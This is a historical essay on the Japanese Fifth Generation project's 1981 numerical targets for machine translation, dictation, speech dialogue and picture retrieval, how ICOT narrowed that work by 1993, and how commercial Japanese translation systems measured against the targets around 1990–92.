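# The Fifth Generation project's 1981 targets for machine translation, speech and image understanding

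## What the 1981 report promised

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project was a Japanese national research project to build computers that reason with stored knowledge. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) sponsored the project, which ran from 1982 to 1992–93. Its name refers to the generation after the "fourth generation" machines that Japanese makers were then preparing for the 1980s.

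The plan came out of a study that the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC) ran from 1979 to 1981. JIPDEC was a non-profit organisation that the government and the computer industry had helped to found in 1967. It published the results in English in the autumn of 1981, in the *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980*. Most of the plan concerned new hardware and software for reasoning, but JIPDEC also set numerical targets for systems that would translate between languages, turn speech into text, converse aloud, and store and retrieve pictures.

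### Origins of the plan

MITI wanted Japan to lead the world in computing. JIPDEC's interim summary of June 1980, *第5世代の電子計算機に関する調査研究中間成果報告* (1980), states the aim in those terms and admits that Japanese computer technology had so far relied on imitating and following IBM. The target year was already 1990.

A year later JIPDEC argued that Japan had become an "economic power" and should stop playing catch-up. It said leadership in computing would give Japanese industry creative technology of its own and give the country bargaining power abroad. JIPDEC also expected computers to help with domestic problems. Farming, fishing, distribution and public services lagged far behind manufacturing in productivity, the country had little land or energy, and people of 65 or older would make up 12% of the population by 1990. It expected machine translation to ease international exchange, reduce trouble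 caused by misunderstanding, and help firms prepare documents for overseas bids.

In its first-year report of March 1980, JIPDEC's *第5世代の電子計算機に関する調査研究報告書* (1980), the subcommittee on social conditions expected that machine translation would "of course" exist by 1990. It worried that the social problems it had described were not vivid enough to win public support for the project, so it wanted goals that people could easily grasp. One of its suggestions was the automatic translation of Japanese text by microcomputer. The numerical targets came from a later stage of the study.

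Tohru Moto-oka, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tokyo, chaired the committee. Its members came from universities, government laboratories, the state telephone company NTT, and computer makers such as Fujitsu, Hitachi and Toshiba. Kazuhiro Fuchi of the Electrotechnical Laboratory, a government research centre, led the subcommittee on basic theory. Makoto Nagao of Kyoto University, a specialist in machine translation, sat on that subcommittee and on the main committee.

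The committee presented its plans to foreign researchers at a conference in Tokyo on 19–22 October 1981. JIPDEC (1982) printed the programme and a record of the closing panel, where the reactions were friendly but included some criticism. Jacques-Louis Lions, president of the French computing institute INRIA, agreed with most of the goals but thought the planners had not consulted users enough. C. Read, who directed a research organisation owned by the major British banks, had "grave reservations" about going ahead with the engineering without parallel studies of what the technology should be used for.

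In 1981 JIPDEC could only propose an impartial central body to represent government, industry and universities. The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which later carried out the project, did not yet exist.

### A computer that reasons

JIPDEC called the idea behind the plan "knowledge information processing". An ordinary computer follows a procedure that a programmer has written out step by step. The new machine would hold facts and rules about a subject in a "knowledge base" and work out answers from them by logical inference. JIPDEC planned to replace the conventional computer's central processor with an inference machine, its main memory and file system with a knowledge base machine, and its input and output devices with an "intelligent interface".

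Such a machine would answer a question in several steps. The user speaks, types or supplies a picture. The system uses its knowledge of language or pictures to analyse the input's structure, then its meaning in context. This produces a description of the problem, usually with gaps because people leave things out. The system fills the gaps from its knowledge of the subject, infers an answer, removes what the user already knows, and expresses the rest in language. Translation, speech and picture systems would use the same processes. JIPDEC classed them among five "basic application systems", general-purpose systems that were useful in themselves and had parts other applications could reuse. The other two were a question-answering system and a problem solver, which was to handle mathematical formulas and play the board game Go.

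JIPDEC measured speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS), where one inference is a single step of a syllogism. It aimed for 100 million to 1 billion LIPS. It estimated that computers of the day needed 100 to 1,000 machine instructions per inference and managed 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS, so the planned machine would be at least 1,000 and perhaps 100,000 times faster. Its database would hold 100 to 1,000 gigabytes.

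JIPDEC sought such a large jump in speed because of what it thought had gone wrong before. It wrote that research on machine translation had declined after a problem that once looked easy turned out to be too hard, and that work on language in general had not got beyond small vocabularies and narrow subjects. It gave three reasons: researchers tended to be content with solving a problem in principle, preparing the data and programs for an experiment took a lot of work, and computers designed for arithmetic were too slow at inference for large experiments. It judged the last of these the most damaging. The application targets therefore rest on the assumption that more computing power of the right kind would remove the main obstacle to handling language, speech and pictures. If the main obstacle was something else, such as the work of writing down enough knowledge, a machine could reach the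 full billion LIPS and still translate badly.

### The targets

JIPDEC planned to complete prototypes of the whole system in 1990. The work would have initial, intermediate and final stages, with targets reviewed every three to four years, and the final targets could change in light of new results. JIPDEC wanted them to be ambitious enough to stimulate original research without losing sight of economics, and it considered learning early that an approach fails as important as success. "Promise" is therefore a slightly strong word for these targets, but they were definite goals with a date. JIPDEC stated the main ones twice, in a short list of final performances and in detailed sheets for each research theme.

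| System | Interim target | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 5,000 words, as an aid to translators | Several languages; 100,000 words; 90% accuracy, with humans handling the other 10%; every step from composing the text to printing the translation; cost at most 30% of human translation |
| Phonetic typewriter | Several hundred to several thousand words, in simple sentences | About 10,000 words, with analysis of meaning, automatic correction of errors, and readable sentences as output |
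| Speech-responding system | Several thousand words | About 10,000 words, with a grasp of the meaning of questions and natural conversation |
| Speaker identification | 50 to 60 speakers | Several hundred speakers, within a practical time |
| Picture and image system | About 10,000 items, at about half the final speed | About 100,000 items; storage within a few seconds, retrieval in 100 milliseconds on average |

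A phonetic typewriter is now called a dictation system. The speech-responding system was meant for telephone enquiries, and JIPDEC also had in mind speech input and output for the translation system. The first stage of work on translation would produce trial grammars for the various languages and a study of "intermediate languages", notations that stand between the source text and the translation. A database of specialised terms would follow. The interim figure of 5,000 words appears only in the schedule of work, with no accuracy or cost figure. Between the interim and final targets, the vocabulary had to grow twentyfold and the system had to change from a translator's aid into one that did nine-tenths of the job.

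The cost target, "30% or less than that by translators", is clumsily worded in English. The calculations below use the more natural reading, a cost of at most 30% of the price of human translation, though the phrase could conceivably mean a saving of 30%.

A second group of targets was for the intelligent interface, the part of the core system that people would use to communicate with the machine. Its vocabulary was to cover computing and one branch of science and technology, including everyday terms. It had to adapt to individual speakers and also handle "unspecified speakers", meaning people whose voices were new to it. It was to recognise speech in almost real time and speak both Japanese and English. It was also to handle pictures as complex as small to medium-sized machine drawings and medical photographs. The interim target was 70% of that complexity, with method taking priority over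 speed.

These interface requirements make the speech targets considerably harder than they appear in the table. A machine that recognizes 10,000 words from one speaker who waits after each sentence is much easier to build than one that recognizes the same words from anyone, as fast as they talk. JIPDEC listed the two sets of requirements under separate themes, but it said that the finished speech system must match the interface, which suggests that it wanted the system to meet both at once.

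### 90% of what?

JIPDEC wanted a Go program that played at about amateur grade 1, which anyone can test by having the program play ranked amateurs. The target of 90% accuracy in translation is much harder to test, because JIPDEC did not define accuracy. The figure could refer to words, sentences or whole documents, and a correct translation could mean one that a reader can understand or one fit to print.

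If a machine translates 1,000 sentences of 20 words each and gets 90% of the sentences right, a translator has 100 to repair. If it instead gets 90% of the words right, and errors fall on words independently, the chance that a sentence has no error is 0.9 to the power 20, or about 12%. The translator then has about 878 sentences to repair.

The gap matters because of the cost limit. If a human translator charges one unit per sentence, the whole job costs 1,000 units by hand and the limit is 300.

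On the sentence reading, the translator can discard all 100 bad sentences and retranslate them for 100 units. That leaves 200 units for the computer, for entering and printing the text, and for checking. Somebody has to read all 1,000 sentences to find the 100 bad ones, because JIPDEC did not require the system to flag its own mistakes. The target still looks attainable if processing and checking a sentence costs no more than a fifth of the price of translating it.

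On the word reading, retranslating the bad sentences would cost 878 units, nearly three times the limit, so the translator would have to patch them instead. Even if the computer and the checking were free, the repairs could cost no more than about a third as much as retranslation. If the computer and the checking took the same 200 units as before, that share would fall to about 11%. The remaining 100 units would have to cover 2,000 wrong words, at 0.05 units each, which is the cost of translating one word by hand. An editor who has to go back to the original to see what a garbled sentence meant would struggle to work at that rate.

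The figure of 878 assumes that errors are independent, which is crude because real errors cluster. One misread phrase can spoil half a sentence and leave its neighbours untouched. If the 2,000 wrong words filled exactly 100 sentences, the two readings would give the same result. If the errors were spread evenly, two to a sentence, all 1,000 sentences would need repair. Getting 90% of words right is therefore compatible with anything from 100 to 1,000 faulty sentences.

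The standard is far stricter if the 90% refers to whole documents. If the job is divided into 50 documents of 20 sentences each, about 99.5% of the sentences must be right for 90% of the documents to be faultless, again assuming independent errors. That leaves the translator only about five sentences to repair. It is hard to believe that anyone in 1981 meant this, especially since a tenth of the work was set aside for translators.

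Of the three, the sentence reading seems to fit JIPDEC's words best. JIPDEC wrote that translators would process "the remaining 10%", and a translator can work on a separate sentence or passage, but hardly on a single word. The cost limit also fits this reading much better. This is an inference from the wording, and a system could reach 90% under one reading but fall far short under another.

The kind of text and the pair of languages matter about as much as the unit. JIPDEC asked for "multi-lingual" translation without saying how many languages or which. Its plan for a database of specialised terms suggests technical documents, and it mentioned contracts and instruction manuals when discussing engineering firms. A system might reach 90% on manuals in one narrow field, with a dictionary prepared for the purpose, and do much worse on newspapers. It might likewise do well between two closely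 related languages and much worse between Japanese and English. JIPDEC also did not say whether the 100,000 words were for each language or for all of them together. A word capacity is the number of different words a system can handle, and does not measure how often it handles them correctly.

### Speech and pictures

The report gives no accuracy figure for speech. By the arithmetic used for translation, a dictation system that gets 95% of words right will produce about 36% of 20-word sentences without error, and one that gets 99% right will produce about 82%. Most people would find the first tiresome and the second useful, yet both could have a vocabulary of 10,000 words. JIPDEC asked for sentences that are easy to understand, which excludes very poor performance, but it gave no test for this.

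The request for automatic correction of errors is ambiguous. The short list of targets refers to errors "in speech", which suggests that the machine should correct the speaker's mistakes. The detailed sheet places the correction during recognition, which suggests that the machine should correct its own. JIPDEC also did not say whether users of the typewriter could pause between words. For speaker identification, it set no error rate and asked only that the time taken be "practical".

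The 1981 report gives a target vocabulary of about 10,000 words for both the phonetic typewriter and the speech-responding system, and no larger figure for speech. The 100,000-word figure is for translation. Some later accounts say the plan called for speech vocabularies of tens of thousands of words. They may have mixed up the two figures, but this is only a guess.

The picture targets, by contrast, have clear numbers, most of which could be checked with a stopwatch, but none requires the system to recognise what a picture shows. JIPDEC called it an "applied picture and image understanding system" and then specified how many items it should store and how quickly it should store and retrieve them. The planned work was of the same kind: a picture database machine, a storage and retrieval system, and a language for requesting pictures.

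How hard it would be to meet the 100-millisecond target depends on what the user can ask for. Fetching picture number 48,213 in that time requires fast disks and a good index. Finding every drawing that contains a certain kind of valve also requires software that can recognise the valve, unless a person has labelled the drawings beforehand. JIPDEC wanted the pictures stored "structurally", in a form that the rest of the system could reason with, so it evidently hoped for more than retrieval by label. But a system that only retrieved labelled pictures would meet the numerical targets. JIPDEC also set no size for a picture. If the planned database held only pictures, each could take up 1 to 10 megabytes.

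The interface target for machine drawings and medical photographs comes closer to understanding in the ordinary sense. JIPDEC gave no accuracy or speed figures for it. The only number is an interim figure of 70% of complexity, and JIPDEC did not say how to measure a picture's complexity.

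## What became of the targets inside the project, 1982 to 1993

When the project ended in 1993, ICOT had no translation system and no working speech or picture interface. In a detailed research plan of March 1982, JIPDEC had kept most of the targets and raised some. ICOT then narrowed the speech and picture work, starting in the middle stage of its programme, which began in 1985. In 1987 its research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, told a conference on machine translation that the project did not directly include machine translation.

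### The plan of March 1982

Moto-oka again chaired the committee behind the plan, and its members included Fuchi and officials from MITI. JIPDEC now proposed ten research themes and a new list of basic application systems. Translation stayed on the list. The other entries were "consultation systems", which would give expert advice in fields such as medical diagnosis, and a system to help people write programs. Speech and pictures moved into the intelligent interface, and the list no longer included the problem solver that was to play Go.

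For translation, the final target did not change. The Japanese wording makes clear that the whole job was to cost at most 30% of what human translation would cost, not 30% less. The interim target rose from 5,000 words to 20,000 and gained an accuracy requirement of 95%, which is higher than the 90% required at the end. The plan doesn't explain the difference. JIPDEC may have expected accuracy to fall as the vocabulary grew fivefold between the interim and final systems, or the 95% may include corrections by the people who were to work with the interim system.

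JIPDEC also set a target for analysing language in general, as a foundation for translation. The finished interface was to have a basic vocabulary of 10,000 words, excluding technical terms, and no more than 2,000 grammar rules. It was to find the correct grammatical structure of 99% of the sentences it received. JIPDEC specified the unit for this target, as it did for speech, but not for the 90% translation target. If that target also referred to sentences, about another 9% of sentences could be parsed correctly but still contain errors of meaning or wording.

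The speech target changed most. The 1981 report set a target vocabulary of about 10,000 words and gave no accuracy figure. The 1982 plan raised the vocabulary to 50,000 words, with 95% of words recognised correctly and a processing time of at most three times the length of the utterance. Later accounts that mention speech vocabularies of tens of thousands of words therefore probably draw on the 1982 plan, rather than confusing the speech target with the translation target. The schedule of work still used the lower figure, requiring the phonetic typewriter and the spoken interface for translation each to handle 10,000 words or more.

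In other respects JIPDEC made the speech task easier. The system had to recognise carefully pronounced Japanese from "multiple speakers", whereas the earlier interface target had included speakers whose voices were new to the machine. Processing could take three times the length of the utterance, which is slower than "almost real time". The machine still had to speak English but no longer had to recognise it. Speaker identification no longer appeared among the speech tasks. The accuracy target of 95% of words was also modest for dictation, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

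For pictures, JIPDEC kept the figure of 100,000 items but left out the storage and retrieval times. It emphasized a picture database, and the first thing to build was a workstation for editing and tidying up drawings.

### Translation leaves the programme

JIPDEC planned an initial stage of three years, a middle stage of four and a final stage of three. The initial stage would produce a vocabulary of 3,000 words with examples of use, a core grammar of at most 800 rules for Japanese and English, and the core of a Japanese–English translation system. JIPDEC scheduled full-scale work on translation for the middle stage and after in the summary volume of the plan. The 20,000-word system was therefore due by early 1989.

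In September 1987, well into that middle stage, Fuchi told the Machine Translation Summit at Hakone that the project "does not directly include machine translation" (Fuchi, 1987, *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*). He described language processing as one of its main research themes and translation as a likely future application. He said the project would contribute "element technology", the components from which others could build translators.

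He had a technical argument for this division of labour. A translator analyses a text in one language, represents its meaning, and generates a text in another. A question-answering system follows the same steps, with a question in place of the source text and an answer in place of the translation. Research on understanding language should therefore help translation even if nobody in the project builds a translator. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a translator also needs dictionaries that link two languages and has to choose among renderings that are all grammatical.

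Fuchi listed three problems for future translation systems: how to represent knowledge on a computer, how to acquire large amounts of it, and how to process it. ICOT worked mainly on representation and processing. For acquisition, Fuchi looked to other projects, including CYC, an American attempt to write down common-sense knowledge, and the Japan Electronic Dictionary Research Institute, whose work had begun as an idea inside the Fifth Generation project.

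Fuchi's statement accurately described ICOT's work in 1987, but not the plan of 1982. He did not say when or why the translation prototype had left the programme. Five years earlier, he had sat on the committee that set the prototype's required vocabulary, accuracy and cost limit.

### Grammars as logic programs

ICOT's language research grew out of Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of facts and rules and running it means searching for a proof. Prolog itself came out of research on machine translation, and grammars fit it well. Fuchi's example was the rule that a sentence consists of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, which becomes this clause:

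`s(s(NP,VP),S0,S2) :- np(NP,S0,S1), vp(VP,S1,S2)`

It means that the words from point S0 to point S2 form a sentence if those from S0 to S1 form a noun phrase and those from S1 to S2 form a verb phrase. Prolog analyses a string of words by trying to prove that the whole string is a sentence, and the terms NP and VP record the structure it finds.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to write a separate parser, the program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure. Conditions about meaning can go into the same clause, so the machine checks grammar and meaning together. But Prolog gets stuck on rules that begin with the thing they define. For example, a noun phrase can consist of a noun phrase plus "of the system". To prove that it has found a noun phrase, Prolog must first prove that it has found a noun phrase, so it never gets any further.

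Yuji Matsumoto's BUP system avoided the loop by working upwards from the words, following one possible analysis at a time. A later system, SAX, also worked upwards but pursued the alternatives side by side. Its designers meant it for parallel computers, though it turned out to be fast on ordinary ones too. Fuchi published times for three English sentences on a VAX 785 minicomputer:

| Sentence | Structures found | BUP | SAX |
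|---|---|---|---|
| 21 words | 5 | 112.5 seconds | 1.75 seconds |
| 20 words | 1 | 23.49 seconds | 0.77 seconds |
| 19 words | 6 | 61.49 seconds | 1.01 seconds |

SAX was between 30 and 64 times faster than BUP, but some of the gain may have come from the compilers rather than the parsing method. BUP ran under a commercial Prolog compiler, and SAX under a compiler that ICOT had written for a different logic language, Guarded Horn Clauses. Fuchi took the times as evidence that logic programming was practical for language work, but the evidence is thin because the test used only three sentences and included no conventional parser.

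The times, which cover syntax only, suggest that speed was not the main obstacle. At the average of the three SAX times, a 1980s minicomputer would parse 1,000 such sentences in about 20 minutes. That is fast enough to be useful to a translator, and it needed no inference machine. But SAX found five structures for one sentence and six for another, and a translator has to pick the right one. That takes knowledge of what the words mean and what the text is about, which a faster parser does not supply.

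ICOT built DUALS, an experimental system for understanding discourse. Its designers drew on situation semantics, a theory in which the meaning of an utterance depends on both the situation it describes and the one in which someone says it. They combined this with a theory of what speakers do with words, such as asking or promising. Kuniaki Mukai wrote CIL, a language for the system that extended Prolog with incomplete descriptions and with constraints that later information could satisfy. This suits conversation, where a listener often has to wait to learn whom "she" refers to. Fuchi described the design of DUALS but gave no vocabulary size or success rate, so it can't be compared with the targets.

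### From dialogue systems to grammars and dictionaries

The fullest account of what happened next is the official final evaluation of 30 March 1993, *第五世代コンピュータ・プロジェクト最終評価報告書*, by the 電子計算機基礎技術開発推進委員会 (roughly, "committee for promoting the development of basic computer technology"). The report is favourable to the project throughout, so its admissions about language, speech and images are stronger evidence than its praise.

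Until about the middle of the project, ICOT built trial systems that held conversations based on selected example sentences. The researchers concluded that smooth conversation also required rules for how sentences connect, which they lacked because existing grammars covered only single sentences, and a huge stock of background knowledge about the subject and everything related to it, which they also lacked. They stopped giving priority to systems that ran from end to end on a few examples, which the committee called "toy systems", and worked on separate components instead. ICOT lacked the means to collect the background knowledge, so it relied on the dictionary institute and CYC, as Fuchi had suggested.

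The components were solid work. ICOT wrote Japanese grammars in two frameworks, along with tools for developing and testing them. It extracted rules about context from newspaper editorials. One program planned an argument, including examples, likely objections and replies, before putting it into sentences. ICOT also compiled a dictionary of about 100,000 words and made several of its tools available for ordinary UNIX computers.

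The size of ICOT's dictionary happens to match the 100,000-word vocabulary in the translation target, but the two are not comparable because the dictionary mainly recorded the forms of Japanese words. A translation system would also need their meanings and their equivalents in at least one other language.

The speech and image targets fared worse. The committee 電子計算機基礎技術開発推進委員会 explained that processing speech and images as knowledge, rather than only as numerical data, had turned out to require an enormous body of organised background knowledge. From the middle stage, ICOT therefore focused its interface work on language and concentrated on ways to represent and process knowledge. The committee acknowledged that the work did not produce a concrete interface system, but said the underlying techniques had proved useful in other applications.

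This explanation is only partly convincing. Background knowledge helps a machine to decide what a speaker meant or what a photograph shows. But much of JIPDEC's planned speech work was lower-level, such as picking out individual sounds and adapting to different voices, and the main numerical target for pictures was a database of 100,000 items. A decision to spend the money on the core machine would explain why these were dropped, whereas a shortage of knowledge does not. The committee described such a process elsewhere in the evaluation, saying that ICOT compared the research topics as work went on and kept those most important to the central goal.

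Brian Gaines, a computer scientist who followed the Japanese programmes, said in 1986 that ICOT's work involved no direct research on human–computer interaction. This was a slight overstatement, given the dialogue experiments, but it fairly described the project's priorities, even though the interface was still one of its official themes.

### What the project delivered

The project lasted 11 years, one more than planned, and cost about 54 billion yen. Its main product was a family of parallel inference machines, computers that divide a reasoning task among many processors. ICOT built five models with more than 1,000 processors in total. The largest had 512 processors and reached a peak of 156 million LIPS (logical inferences per second), which the committee estimated was about 100 times the speed of a large general-purpose computer. That peak was near the bottom of the original target range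 of 100 million to 1 billion LIPS, which the 1982 plan had repeated.

The machines came with an operating system, a database, about 20 experimental applications and KL1, a programming language for parallel reasoning. One application compared protein sequences. Another, HELIC-II, suggested how the law might apply to a criminal case by searching for similar precedents. Using 64 processors cut part of that search from over two hours to about three minutes. A theorem prover settled part of an open question in algebra. The Go program played at about the level of an intermediate amateur and came fourth in a world championship for computers in 1992, but it was weaker than JIPDEC had asked for.

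| Target area | Plan of March 1982 | Position in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Final target unchanged; interim system of 20,000 words | Grammars, dictionary and parsers, but no translation system among the reported results |
| Speech | 50,000 words, 95% of them recognised correctly | Narrowed from the middle stage; no concrete interface system |
| Pictures | 100,000 items, with no retrieval time | Narrowed from the middle stage; no concrete interface system |
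| Inference speed | 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | Peak of 156 million LIPS |

The 1981 targets assumed that slow computers were the main obstacle to handling language. ICOT built a much faster machine for reasoning, but the committee still concluded that general-purpose translation had to wait for better ways of handling knowledge, and that systems built with the techniques of the day worked only within restricted subjects. The project did not test the assumption cleanly, because ICOT gave up building complete dialogue systems before the large machines were ready. However, the researchers attributed that decision to a lack of rules and knowledge, not a lack of speed.

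### Did the 1981 targets bind the project?

Andrew Pollack reported in *The New York Times* in June 1992 that the project was ending without meeting many of its ambitious goals. Critics who say this compare the results with what the Japanese planners announced in 1981. The project's leaders and defenders reply that its aim was always to develop basic technology, and that translation and speech were examples of what people might later do with it.

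The official evaluation supports the defenders. 電子計算機基礎技術開発推進委員会 wrote that the real purpose of the experimental applications was to test the new technology, not to produce the applications themselves. It similarly described the interface themes as work that would build on the core technology and help verify it.

The planning documents are harder to reconcile with the defenders' account. JIPDEC set a cost limit for translation in 1981 and repeated it in 1982, which an illustration of future use would not normally need. In the 1982 plan, JIPDEC also wrote that the basic application systems would serve to evaluate the new computer at each stage, and that they were at the same time major goals of the project in themselves. The defenders' account includes only the evaluation role.

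The committee's use of the early figures weakens the defence further. To show that the inference machine was a success, it noted that the machine had comfortably beaten the "initial target" of 100 million LIPS. In the 1982 plan, the targets for speech and pictures appear two pages after that figure, in the same chapter on overall goals. If the project could be judged against the figure for inference speed, it could also be judged against the figures for speech, which the committee did not mention.

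The defenders have a better case on how firm the targets were. JIPDEC's plan was a proposal, and JIPDEC had said from the start that it would revise the targets as results came in. A ten-year research project that never dropped a line of work would be badly run. The plan also left serious work on translation until the middle stage, so ICOT could drop it without abandoning a half-built system. On this view, the targets were real but provisional, and the project's managers were entitled to change them.

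That defence is better than the claim that the applications were only ever illustrations, and it fits the documents, but it would be stronger if the managers had recorded the change. The committee gave a reason and an approximate date for the change in speech and images, though only in 1993. Neither Fuchi nor the committee identified a decision to drop the translation target. ICOT never built a translator to test against the target of 90% accuracy, so the project did not measure how far out of reach that target was.

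## Machine translation measured against its target

Other Japanese organisations did build translators, and by 1992 about 20 systems were on sale or in development. Their dictionaries were often several times larger than JIPDEC had asked for, but their output needed heavy correction. A finished page typically cost 60% to 75% as much as human translation, above the limit of 30%.

### From titles to abstracts

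When JIPDEC published its targets, the best Japanese systems translated titles. In 1978, Makoto Nagao's group at Kyoto University completed TITRAN, which translated the titles of English research papers into Japanese. Researchers at Tsukuba Science City tried it as a quick way to scan new literature. Nagao recalled in *Machine translation*, about a decade later, that systems for translating Japanese titles into English and French followed in 1980 and 1981. Even typing Japanese into a computer was awkward until word processors spread in the early 1980s.

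The success with titles persuaded the government to fund a harder task, translating abstracts of scientific papers between Japanese and English. The Mu project began this work in 1982 under the Science and Technology Agency, with MITI's cooperation but separately from the Fifth Generation project. Nagao, who had sat on JIPDEC's committee, led Mu. Kyoto University wrote the core software and grammars, and three public bodies handled the dictionaries and the rest of the system.

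The work was slow because the dictionary needed so much detail. In a December 1984 lecture, *機械翻訳とMuプロジェクト*, 坂本 (Sakamoto) explained that the team described Japanese with 33 "cases", the roles a phrase can play in a sentence, such as agent, tool or starting point. For each sense of each verb, someone had to write down which roles it takes and what sorts of noun can fill them. The team was then working on about 3,000 verbs and had more than 2,000 grammar rules.

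The project ended in 1986 with a prototype in each direction. The Japan Information Center of Science and Technology (JICST), a public body that publishes abstracts, took over the Japanese-to-English prototype. The prototype's dictionary held about 70,000 words, mostly from computing and electrical engineering, far too few for abstracts from every science. JICST expanded it to 200,000 words and was still dissatisfied. According to Nagao, JICST reached the expected translation rate only at 540,000 words. JIPDEC's target of 100,000 words was therefore probably too low for a system covering all of science. However, JICST also improved other parts of the system, and Nagao gave no figure for the rate.

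Meanwhile, nearly every large Japanese computer and electronics company built its own system. Most wanted to translate the manuals for products they sold abroad, and manuals made up about 80% of machine translation use in the country. Each company also compiled its own dictionary, which MITI considered wasteful. In 1986 the ministry set up the Japan Electronic Dictionary Research Institute (EDR) to build a shared one, an idea first conceived within the Fifth Generation project. The government paid 70% of the cost and eight companies paid the rest.

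EDR planned general dictionaries of 200,000 words each for English and Japanese, and linked the words to a shared stock of about 400,000 concepts. The shared concepts help where words in the two languages don't match one to one. English "horizon", for instance, corresponds to two Japanese words, one for the line between earth and sky and one for the line between sea and sky. Another EDR dictionary recorded which words go together, so that a program would write "drive a car" but not "drive a bike". The EDR project was to last nine years, so it could not have supplied a finished dictionary by 1990. In early 1992 outsiders could obtain the word lists, but the main dictionaries still had no release date.

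### How a rule-based system worked

Most of these systems worked in three stages: analysis of the source sentence, transfer into the other language, and generation of the new sentence. This method fails even on a short English sentence such as "I shot the man with a gun". *機械翻訳研究の変遷と動向* (1985), by a lecturer from Kyushu University, uses this example to show that a sentence can have two correct grammatical structures, each requiring a different Japanese translation.

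The program first looks up each word and finds that "shot" can be the past tense of "shoot". It then parses the sentence and gets two structures. In one, "with a gun" belongs to "shot" and describes how the shooting was done. In the other, it belongs to "the man" and identifies which man was hit. The program turns each structure into a diagram with the verb at the top and the nouns labelled by role. "I" is the agent and "man" is the object. In the first structure, "gun" is labelled as the tool.

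The program chooses between structures by checking the kinds of meaning that the dictionary assigns to each word. *JTEC Panel Report on Machine Translation In Japan* (Carbonell, Rich and colleagues, 1992) gives an example where this works: "He saw a dog with a rhinestone collar." The dictionary can specify that "see" goes with instruments for viewing. A collar is not one, so it must belong to the dog. If the phrase were "with his telescope", the same check would attach it to "saw". But a gun is both a tool for shooting and something a man may carry, so both structures pass.

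Transfer replaces the English words and roles with Japanese ones, so the program must choose one meaning for the phrase. It becomes *jū de*, "by means of a gun", if the gun is the tool, or *jū o motta*, "who had a gun", if the man was carrying it. Generation then moves the verb to the end and adds the particles that mark subject and object. Both results are good Japanese, so a translator checking the output would have to go back to the English, and probably to the sentence before it, to find out whether the program had chosen correctly.

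The commercial systems translated one sentence at a time, so they could not use the preceding sentence as context. Carbonell and colleagues thought choosing among grammatical analyses by their meaning was the largest single obstacle to technical success. The difficulty grows quickly with sentence length. A sentence with two independent two-way ambiguities has four readings, and one with ten has 1,024. Nagao reported that machines successfully translated more than 80% of Japanese sentences shorter than 20 characters, less than 30% of those longer than 60, and almost none of those longer than 100. His group had recently found a method that raised the success rate for sentences longer than 100 characters to 66%.

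### What the American panel found

The Japanese Technology Evaluation Center (JTEC), a programme that assessed Japanese research for the US government, sent a panel of six American specialists to Japan in November 1990. The panel visited 25 organisations in a week, and individual members visited three more. Their report is the best evidence for the state of the art at JIPDEC's deadline, since most of its figures date from between the visit and mid-1991, but most of the figures on quality and cost came from companies that sold or used the systems, and the panel could not check them independently.

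The panel listed dictionaries of 50,000 to 800,000 entries, many of them above 300,000. The largest totals included specialised terms. NEC's PIVOT system had a general Japanese–English dictionary of 90,000 entries, plus 600,000 technical entries. Fujitsu's ATLAS-II had 70,000 general entries in each direction and 300,000 technical ones.

The panel counted 17 developers working on Japanese-to-English translation and 15 on English-to-Japanese. The count covered both mature products and small prototypes. Fujitsu was also experimenting with output in German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Korean, but nearly all the regular use the panel saw was between English and Japanese.

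Adding languages took a lot of work because transfer rules are specific to a pair of languages and a direction. A system with *n* languages needs *n*(*n* − 1) sets of rules, or 72 for the nine official languages of the European Community at the time. With the "intermediate languages" that JIPDEC had proposed to study, each language needs only one program to translate into the shared notation and one to translate out of it, or 18 programs for nine languages. A consortium organised by MITI, the Center of the International Cooperation for Computerization (CICC), was trying this approach with Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Malay and Indonesian, using EDR's concepts as the notation. It aimed for more than 90% accuracy, but only on grammatical texts whose words were all in the dictionary. When the panel visited, the prototype could translate a set of 500 sentences.

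Fujitsu claimed 80% accuracy for systems adapted to a customer's texts and somewhat less for general text. Hitachi said its HICATS system translated 80% of sentences correctly after about six person-years of work on a specialised dictionary. The patent information organisation JAPIO, which used HICATS, tested it on 5,000 titles. JAPIO could use 40% of the translations unchanged, 26% needed slight changes, 32% needed substantial revision, and the system failed to translate the other 2%. This is the most informative result because a user ran the test and described the categories, and because titles are among the easiest things to translate.

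The panel also brought a short passage in each language and asked its hosts to run both through the systems on the spot. The test was informal, and some systems lacked the necessary vocabulary. One Japanese sentence said that the world now expected Japan to lead, and that many Japanese were probably perplexed by this. One system's translation ended "a Japanese will be also a frequent thing". Another system produced "the expected and confused Japanese will be many things".

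People therefore had to edit the text before translation, after it, or both. Beforehand, an editor split long sentences and marked ambiguous words. Afterwards, a translator corrected the output against the original. International Business Service (IBS), a translation bureau using PIVOT, timed the steps for sentences averaging 21 words. Preparing a sentence took 0.6 minutes, correcting the machine's grammatical analysis took 5.1, and rewriting the translation took 1.6. The whole process took 27% longer than translating by hand, but IBS still found it cheaper because lower-paid staff could do much of the work.

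The cost figures depend heavily on whether they include this labour. In *Japanese View of the Future of Machine Translation*, a 1989 report for an electronics industry committee, Nagao gave prices for services with and without correction. He warned that the prices might not be typical, since the services were still experimental. The table compares his prices with the costs two users reported to the panel.

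| Work | Basis of comparison | Share of human cost or price |
|---|---|---|
| Manuals, English to Japanese, at Digital Equipment Corporation's Japanese branch | ¥5,300 a page against ¥9,000, including correction and formatting | 59% |
| Abstracts, Japanese to English, at JICST | Total cost, including editing before and after | 59% |
| Corrected translation over a network, English to Japanese | ¥2,100 a page against ¥2,550 | 82% |
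| Corrected translation over a network, Japanese to English | ¥2,700 a page against ¥3,600 | 75% |
| Uncorrected output, English to Japanese | ¥180 a page against ¥2,550 | 7% |
| Uncorrected output, Japanese to English | ¥360 a page against ¥3,600 | 10% |

Carbonell and colleagues put the usual cost of a fully corrected translation at 65% to 75% of the human cost, but Fujitsu reported that its customers saved 50% on average, and Toshiba reported fourfold gains in productivity on product manuals. If translators were paid at the same rate, a fourfold gain would cut the labour cost to 25%, leaving a little room under the target for the computer and other costs. A few favourable cases may therefore have met the cost target, but the typical general-purpose system raised productivity by only about 30%.

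### The score in 1992

| Part of the target | Position in 1992 | Result |
|---|---|---|
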